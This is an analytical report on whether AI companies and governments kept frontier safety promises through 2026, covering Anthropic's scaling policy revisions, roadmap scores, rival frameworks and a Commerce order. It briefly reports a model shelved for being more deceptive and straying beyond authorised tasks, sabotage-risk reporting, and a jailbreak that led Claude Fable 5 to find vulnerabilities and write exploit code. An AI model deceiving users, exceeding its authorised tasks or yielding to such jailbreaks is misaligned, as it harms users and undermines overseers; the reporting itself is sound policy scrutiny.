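The best-documented late report is Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model card describes how a company built and tested a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without one. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after release.

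Google's model card did not mention outside testers. Google added a reference to them on 28 April but did not name them, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers wrote to Google in August, accusing it of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments.

Google rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and others. But Google also said it gave the institute the model only after the March release. Both statements can be true if the institute tested the model after that release.

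Google published the model's safety report three weeks after people could start using the model, too late to inform anyone's decision about whether to release it. By then, Google was already telling the public that the model beat its competitors by "meaningful margins". A strict reader could argue that the report was not late, because Google called the March version experimental and neither the White House pledges nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing a report.

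OpenAI published the equivalent report for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may be consistent with its White House pledge, which covered only models that were "overall" more powerful than the best of mid-2023. But companies usually judge for themselves which models are powerful enough to count, and outsiders cannot easily check that judgement when a model has no report.

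Companies have a mixed record on testing before release. A number of them had agreed to give the UK institute access to their models before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In late 2024 the UK and US institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, so they did get access in at least some cases. But the UK institute clearly got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro too late.

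The terms of access can also change. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements remained in place after the change of president, which ended Biden's reporting rule, but planners cannot assume that they still cover the same tests.

Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and planned to release the weights by the end of the month. In between, it offered a different kind of early access by inviting security specialists and state authorities to test a version with fewer restrictions. This order is sensible for an open model, because a company can withdraw a preview but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. However, the public could already use the preview during the testing.

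### Which promises are now law?

The companies intended the White House pledges to last until regulations covered the same issues. Regulations now cover the issues in several of the pledges, but only in some places and for some companies.

| Promise | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Required of the largest developers in California |
| Follow the framework | Required of the largest developers in California |
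| Publish a report when releasing a model | Required in California for new frontier models |
| Report serious incidents | Required in California and the EU, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Protect model weights | Required in the EU for models with systemic risk |
| Label AI-made content | Required in the EU and California, with differences in scope |
| Let governments test models before release | Voluntary in the US and UK |
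| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Mostly voluntary |

California's SB 53 made the biggest change. It requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework, and to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include the results of the developer's risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. If Google released a new frontier model today and waited 22 days to publish the report, it would break the law.

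California's law does less about the companies that never published a framework. It covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power. Most of those had already published a framework, and several of the signatories that hadn't are probably too small to be covered. The law also lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the state can force a company to follow its current policy but not the one it promised in Seoul.

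The law can require incident reporting that a company's own policies do not. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of incidents. But California's SB 53 already requires it to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will shorten the usual limit to 72 hours.

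The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for a framework and a report on each model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Companies give these documents to the AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Mistral may therefore have a framework that regulators can read but the public cannot, which would serve much of the purpose of the Seoul pledge without fulfilling it.

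Regulators still depend on the companies' own choices. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as choices. An AI Office inspector could find that a company had followed its framework exactly and still not know whether the framework was strict enough. She proposes a public classification of such choices so that outsiders can compare them.

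Government access to models before release has the least legal backing, since even the AI Office must usually ask for documents before it can evaluate a model. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would let officials see models much earlier.

In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, which the French presidency (Élysée) published on 9 November 2026, policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to build on existing ones, including the Seoul commitments, which at least two signatories had not yet fulfilled in June.

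## Do AI companies keep to their own safety policies?

Companies can rewrite their own frontier safety frameworks, so scoring them fairly requires tracking changes in the wording as well as their conduct. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the longest record. It published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

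### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic built the policy on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated capability. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to add stricter protections against misuse and theft. It called each set of protections an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about future models.

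The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. If those measures were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to stop training or deploying such models.

A footnote allowed an exception to this promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly malicious developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it applied if any competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic could then lower its own protections, though it said it would also press the US government to act.

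Anthropic admitted some small failures in its safety policy's first year. According to the October 2024 entry in its public change log (Anthropic, 2026), it finished one round of model tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they may have underestimated its abilities. Anthropic judged that these failures created minimal risk at most. It then extended the limit from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed testing. That change was a lasting weakening of the policy, whereas the three-day delay hardly matters.

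The most important test of the policy came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it kept a demanding commitment and activated the protections as a precaution. The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

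Anthropic had slightly narrowed the security half of the promise eight days earlier, on 14 May. Until then, the only insiders ASL-3 security did not have to guard against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision also excluded other sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee stealing a model for money. The protections against misuse therefore count as kept, and those against theft count as kept in a somewhat weakened form.

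### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were nearing another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case", a document explaining how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said it was becoming harder to be confident of this. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed the duty to write an affirmative case and the commitment to pause.

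Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not show that they were dangerous, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Second, governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide some protections for the most capable models. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considered its own highest security level "currently not possible". That level is designed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states.

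In the new policy, Anthropic based these reasons on an argument about competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to notice when it reached a threshold, because it would then have to pause.

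Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, defended it in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky accepted that the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause was the biggest change. He stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and said sufficient regulation did not look likely.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy divided the company's earlier commitments into two groups. Anthropic still commits to some measures whatever its competitors do, including keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry.

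As a result, the default changed for cases where Anthropic reaches a threshold and cannot tell how well its competitors protect their models. Under the old policy, it had to apply the strict protections unless it could show that a competitor was doing less. Under the new one, it can apply the weaker protections unless it finds that others are doing more or that it has a clear lead.

The company added some duties in exchange. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, including some models that it uses only internally. It must also publish a roadmap of dated safety goals and make a significant effort to match any competitor's protections that are more effective and cost about the same. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve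 the reviewers.

Another revision in April stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate, as any company is. Before February, Anthropic had told the public when it would have to pause.

### Is a revised promise a broken promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of making the pause commitment look more binding than it was. The main text read like a firm promise, the exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise at face value. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct that impression, although they largely accept its reasons for the change.

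Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It had always described the policy as a living document, and it published the new text with an explanation. By its own assessment, no model had crossed a threshold without the required protections, so it didn't violate the policy by continuing to train and release models. The existing protections also stayed in place.

But the company says in its announcement that it foresaw the main difficulty from the start, which was that one company acting alone would probably find some of the later protections difficult or impossible to achieve. It had hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by then. A promise that depends on that hope should state the condition, so that people who rely on the promise will see it.

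Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about the new version but became more positive after studying it. They compare it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it believed it would lose its influence by pausing. It could also have kept the wording and used the exception, but then it would have been tempted to argue that each new model added little risk. Williams and Freund prefer an honest revision to a promise the company would not have kept.

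They still have substantial concerns. They argue that a pause would have warned the public more strongly than a critical Risk Report can, and that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a company that sees competition as the problem should push harder for regulation. Their approval depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and on how other companies respond.

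For scoring purposes, the pause commitment lapsed, because Anthropic withdrew it after 29 months, before it had ever required a pause. Whether the company also acted in bad faith depends on what it led people to believe, and reasonable people disagree about that. Either way, a planner who in 2025 relied on Anthropic stopping at a particular threshold lost that assurance.

### What happened when Anthropic reached its research threshold

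The threshold introduced in February concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also reaches it if it observes or expects that AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research.

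Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year companies use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so the rate has doubled when companies make an 81-fold gain in one year.

Anthropic's statements about this threshold changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's prospectus. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of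 progress.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. Readers of the public version could not have known that the factor was so close to two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

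The next day, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, went further and concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

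At this threshold, the policy calls for five measures, and Anthropic's progress on them was uneven:

- ambitious security projects, of which two had produced prototypes
- central records of all critical AI development, searched by AI for signs of theft or sabotage, which Anthropic did not plan to complete until January 2027
- systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, which it was running, although it had just retired the roadmap goal that covered them
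- an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards, which it had finished in October
- Risk Reports with outside review, which METR had carried out for one section of the August report.

None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop if it is not ready. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to secure a model able to cause a similar acceleration against theft by states, and to pause if that security was missing, unless it used the exception. That policy's test concerned what a model could do, so a forecast about future models might not have triggered it. Still, Anthropic removed the pause commitment less than nine months before declaring that it had met the threshold where the commitment might have mattered most.

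In the filing, Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. Anthropic's (2026) policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current.

Anthropic did slow down, however. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay in January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably the model acts as intended). According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had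 also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei described the delay as proactive and denied that a security incident had caused it. Neither Nolan nor Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, connects it with the threshold. The delay is therefore not evidence that the if-then commitment worked. It does show that a leading company will sometimes accept a setback that no promise requires. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors were not alarmed, and the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

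Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. This wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested for a legal rule, and it is too early to judge whether Anthropic is keeping the promise.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because he believed AI could be built safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This statement resembles the old pause commitment but has no threshold, test or date, so nobody outside the company could show that it had been broken.

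Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of Anthropic, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", even if they are the best in the industry. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not.

### Anthropic's roadmap goals

The roadmap is better than the policy for counting slips because its goals have dates. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but it publicly grades its own progress on them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of each goal, and the roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) lists every change up to 19 October. The table gives scores for the goals that the company has completed or whose dates have passed.

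| Goal | First target | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 Apr 2026 | Two started by 2 Apr | On time or a day late |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 1 Apr 2026 | Finished 29 Mar | Early |
| Set a new goal on customer data, or announce that there would be none | Six weeks after the report | Announced on 5 May that there would be none | Early |
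| Plan a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 Sep, then "broadly achieved" | Moved by four and a half months |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 Jul 2026 | Complete by 8 Jul | Met, at most a week late |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 Sep 2026 | Finished by 30 Sep | On time |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 Oct 2026 | Some parts done, some cut back | Partly met, then retired |
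| Find ways around safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 Jan 2027 | Finished 6 Oct 2026 | Almost three months early |

Anthropic met six of the eight goals (75%) by their original date or within about a week of it. One of the six was a decision not to set a new goal, which was easy to deliver. Excluding it, Anthropic met five of seven (71%). This record is good compared with that of the public bodies behind the EU's AI Act, although Anthropic both chose the goals and judged whether it had met them.

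The policy proposals cannot be scored more precisely. Anthropic says that as of 8 July it considered its Advanced AI Framework to have fulfilled the goal, but neither log gives the framework's publication date. If Anthropic published it by 1 July, it met the goal on time.

The research environment modelled how Anthropic would work under extreme security, for example on computers cut off from the internet. The first phase was to list the necessary parts and make an initial estimate of costs and timelines. Ten days before the 15 May deadline, the company postponed it to 30 September because it wanted the staff for more general security improvements. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

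By September it had exceeded the first phase's requirements in one respect, by building prototype environments and running real workloads in them. But it had given little attention to the physical security that the plan included. It met the revised date, which was four and a half months later than the original. The roadmap's list of updates records the change of date and the reason for it.

The early result is also the best documented. Anthropic pays outside testers to find jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model into giving forbidden answers. It wanted an internal system that did at least as well as all the testers together. It ran 24 comparisons between the two, covering eight questions on each of three generations of safeguards. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one, and it took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the testers.

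The goal mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but the test's comparison used only the safeguards against biological weapons. As of 19 October, Anthropic had promised a fuller account but had not published it.

The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, a public document describing how the model should behave. Anthropic kept the document up to date and tested its models against it. It also looked inside the models for signs of bad intentions, as planned. But it tested the reliability of its methods less extensively than it had intended. It stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed.

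Stopping a redundant check may be sensible, but Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date and said only that it was reflecting on which goals were most effective for alignment. It had also softened one deadline in July. It was originally supposed to update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the internal version, but now the 90 days start only when it deploys a model trained on the change. "Partly met" is a fairer score than "retired", which could suggest that the goal was dropped before anyone could judge it.

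Five goals remain open. Anthropic is due to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The central development records and a system for investigating cyberattacks without human help are due on 1 January 2027. A policy proposal on the pace of AI is due on 15 January, and the general security improvements are due on 1 July. Amodei's essay discusses the subjects of both proposals, but he called the essay an early outline.

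Self-grading limits what these scores can show, and Williams and Freund compare it to a student grading their own homework. For the security improvements, Anthropic has promised to complete a "strong majority" of a list, and it has redacted parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers. Its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full version, but the public has to trust the company's account.

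### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta changed their policies

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause. The companies' own wording supports that finding to different degrees.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | Weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No training or deployment without adequate protections (May 2025) | Free to pause when it sees fit (April 2026) | Yes |
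| Google DeepMind | "would put on hold further deployment or development" (May 2024) | "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" (February 2025) | Yes |
| OpenAI | Only models rated "high" or below "can be developed further" (December 2023) | "halt further development" at the critical level, with an exception for competition (April 2025) | In part |
| Meta | "Stop development" at the critical level (February 2025) | Unclear | Unclear |

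Google DeepMind made a small but important change to its framework. The first version described what the company would do if a model reached a warning level before the protections were ready, while the next described what a response might include. Even the first version did not strictly promise a pause, because it also allowed other measures, such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model became dangerous without protection. In the 2025 version, Google also warned that it might not adopt the protections unless other developers adopted similar ones.

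OpenAI's case is more mixed. Its 2023 framework rated each model's risk after safeguards on a scale from low to critical. The company could release only models rated medium or below and continue developing only those rated high or below. In 2025 OpenAI simplified the scale to two levels of capability, high and critical. A model at the high level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI must stop developing any model that reaches the critical level until it has defined safeguards for that level.

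OpenAI's text therefore kept the pause but added an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than a general freedom to revise, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

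Meta's February 2025 framework was its first, so there was no earlier promise to weaken. It required staff to stop developing a model that reached the critical level if they could not reduce the risk, and not to release one at the high level. The index's finding about Meta must therefore concern a later change, and the index is the only evidence of that change.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made the changes in the table at least ten months before Anthropic revised its policy. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic's revision would give other companies an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that may still happen. All three companies now make some protections depend on what their competitors do. A planner should not treat their policies as three independent safeguards, because a single careless developer could give all three a reason to do less.

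### When a company accepted the cost

OpenAI provided the clearest example of a company holding back a finished product for safety reasons. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model after internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

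In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. This put it at a disadvantage because competitors release new models every few months. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI kept its commitment in the broad sense that it had a standard, tested the model against it and acted on the result. It is less clear that its published framework required this decision, because the April 2025 version set formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not for deception. OpenAI may therefore have gone further than its written promise, as Anthropic did when it delayed training.

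Anthropic kept another commitment that had a downside for the company. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and by the end of November the company had begun working with them internally. The evaluators may find problems that Anthropic would prefer to keep private, and they could eventually check its performance on goals that it currently grades itself.

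The cases also differ in how easily outsiders could have predicted them. Anthropic published the ASL-3 protections long before it activated them, so a planner could have expected them. Nobody could have derived the six-week delay or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra from a published rule, so a plan written in 2025 could not have counted on either, though both decisions may have made the world safer.

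## Why do some measures slip while others arrive on time or early?

Slippage is often easier to foresee than unexpected restraint, because many of its causes are visible well before the deadline.

Officials and companies usually explain a delay, but the reason they give may not be the actual cause. One way to check is to compare two similar measures, only one of which had the suspected cause, and see whether only that one slipped. Few such pairs exist among AI rules, so the evidence for most causes is suggestive at best.

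### Unfinished standards and premature dates

When companies need a technical standard to carry out a duty, a delay in drafting, voting on or checking the standard also delays the duty. The European Commission, in its proposal to amend the AI Act, and the European Union (2026), in the amendment itself, both gave late standards as a reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems.

The institutions that wrote these explanations wanted the postponement, and the Commission was behind with its own work. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission confirmed it would miss the February 2026 deadline for its guidelines on high-risk systems because it needed time to incorporate comments from interested parties.

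Industry also attacked the Act's duties on general-purpose models, but the code of practice was ready three weeks before those duties were due to start, and they started on time. The high-risk duties faced pressure without usable standards, and legislators postponed them. Missing standards were therefore probably the deciding factor for at least the technical duties, though they cannot explain why the amendment also postponed duties that needed no standard. As a warning sign, planners can look for a law that relies on a document nobody has written yet, especially if the drafters have already missed an interim date.

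Legislators also choose dates before anyone has estimated the work. The Commission requested the AI Act's standards more than a year before the Act entered into force, while legislators were still negotiating the text the standards had to match.

A draft US executive order from May 2026 had a similar weakness. It invited AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) questions whether CAISI, the government's testing body, could handle the work, citing an observation that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified for a 90-day review, CAISI would have had about six reviews under way at once. Under the 30-day limit in the final order, it would have about two. A date or time limit with no published estimate of the staff it requires is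 a warning sign.

### Changes of government, lobbying and lawsuits

A new government can most easily undo measures that its predecessor adopted without the legislature. In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of advanced models under export control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that President Trump rescinded the rule, while *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. A rescission would count as a lapse, whereas the policy Mayer Brown describes would count as non-enforcement. The change of president almost certainly decided the outcome, and the risk was foreseeable when the rule was issued because the election had already taken place.

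Lobbying works fastest when one person can still cancel a measure. Trump planned to sign the order on AI and cybersecurity in front of technology executives on 21 May 2026. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

Unnamed sources gave other explanations. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the president's adviser David Sacks spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor reported that they persuaded the White House to drop the order, which OpenAI supported. But one of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".

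The timing is good evidence that the calls mattered. US lobbying disclosures could not settle the question, because they list spending and subjects but not what a chief executive tells a president by telephone. Any delay the calls caused was small, since Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, 12 days late. The maximum review period had fallen from 90 days to 30, but it is unclear who asked for that.

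Officials who cite fear of losing to China when they delay a measure may believe it or may just find it convenient, and their public statements look the same either way. A measure is most likely to slip when it is still unsigned, the affected companies have direct access to the person who must sign it, and officials have started to call it a threat to national competitiveness.

A lawsuit can delay a measure if a judge blocks it or if officials who already have doubts agree to a pause. Colorado agreed to a pause, while Minnesota fought the same company. The two laws were very different, but the contrast suggests looking at who will defend a measure as well as who might challenge it. An untested legal theory is another sign of risk.

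### Thresholds that are hard to measure

Many AI safety measures apply only once a model reaches a threshold, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack. If tests are inconclusive as a model nears the threshold, whoever applies it can justify either acting or waiting. Anthropic cited ambiguous tests as one reason for dropping its pause commitment.

The choice of test conditions can determine whether a company places a model above or below a risk threshold. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the new model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack. The model did not produce a complete working attack on its own "under the conditions tested", so OpenAI placed it below the company's critical threshold. OpenAI also conceded that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other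 tools.

The US government's threshold is even harder to check. Under Trump's order, officials wrote a framework for voluntary reviews of "covered frontier models". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework defines these as closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term. A classified benchmark measures models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets that standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes.

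Planners can spot this problem early by asking the people in charge which test result would make them act. If they cannot name one before the model exists, they are unlikely to agree on one when a launch is at stake.

### A promise that depends on a rival

Keeping some promises puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't keep them too. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each promise to spend three extra months testing their next model. Their market is worth 12 points. If they launch together, each earns 6. If only one waits, the company that rushes earns 10 and the other earns 2. Each rushed launch also takes 2 points from both companies, because an accident would damage trust in the whole industry.

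| | Birch waits | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Alder waits | Alder 6, Birch 6 | Alder 0, Birch 8 |
| Alder rushes | Alder 8, Birch 0 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

If Birch waits, Alder gets 8 points by rushing and 6 by waiting. If Birch rushes, Alder gets 2 points by rushing and none by waiting. Alder gets 2 more points by rushing whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. So both rush and get 2 points each, although both would have had 6 if they had kept their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

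Better information about the rival does not help in a single round, because Alder does better by rushing even if it is sure that Birch will wait. A large enough penalty does help. A fine of 1 point leaves rushing attractive, but a fine of 3 points makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does.

Repetition can replace the fine if each company can see what the other did. Suppose that after one broken promise both companies rush in every later round. Breaking the promise then gains 2 points now but loses 4 in each later round, because each company gets 2 instead of 6. If *d* is the chance that another round follows each one, the expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the promise is at least as good when 4*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, or *d* ≥ 1/3. Companies that believe the next model could decide the race expect few later rounds, so they have less reason to keep their promises.

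Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it dropped its pause commitment, but that does not prove that competition left it no choice. Both Anthropic and OpenAI later held models back without assurance that their rivals would do the same. This can also happen in the game. If a rushed launch did 5 points of harm to each company instead of 2, the harm would outweigh the 4 points gained in sales, and each company would wait whatever the other did. Outsiders cannot see a company's own estimates of these gains and harms, and a company can use competition as an excuse.

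A promise shows an obvious warning sign if it can be relaxed when competitors do less, or if rivals cannot check whether it has been kept. Voluntary government review creates the same problem because, as Frazier and Rozenshtein note, a laboratory that takes part "ships later than one that doesn't". At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). His threat acts like the fine in the game, and his department's actions in June gave companies reason to believe it.

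### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting both models.

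The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, could access the models. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story republished by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They were offline worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

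Lutnick could act under existing law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Its regulations also let BIS tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Just Security notes that the bureau had often used such "is-informed" letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Kessler told Congress that, unlike licences, they also do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

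This power had not been applied to an AI model before, and lawyers thought it fit poorly. The Harvard Law Review points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered all foreign nationals. Mayer Brown adds that BIS had published three opinions since 2009 treating remote access to cloud software as outside export control. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department couldn't already regulate it.

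The letter gave no specific reason for the restrictions. Sacks later said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Kessler told Congress that the decision followed the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

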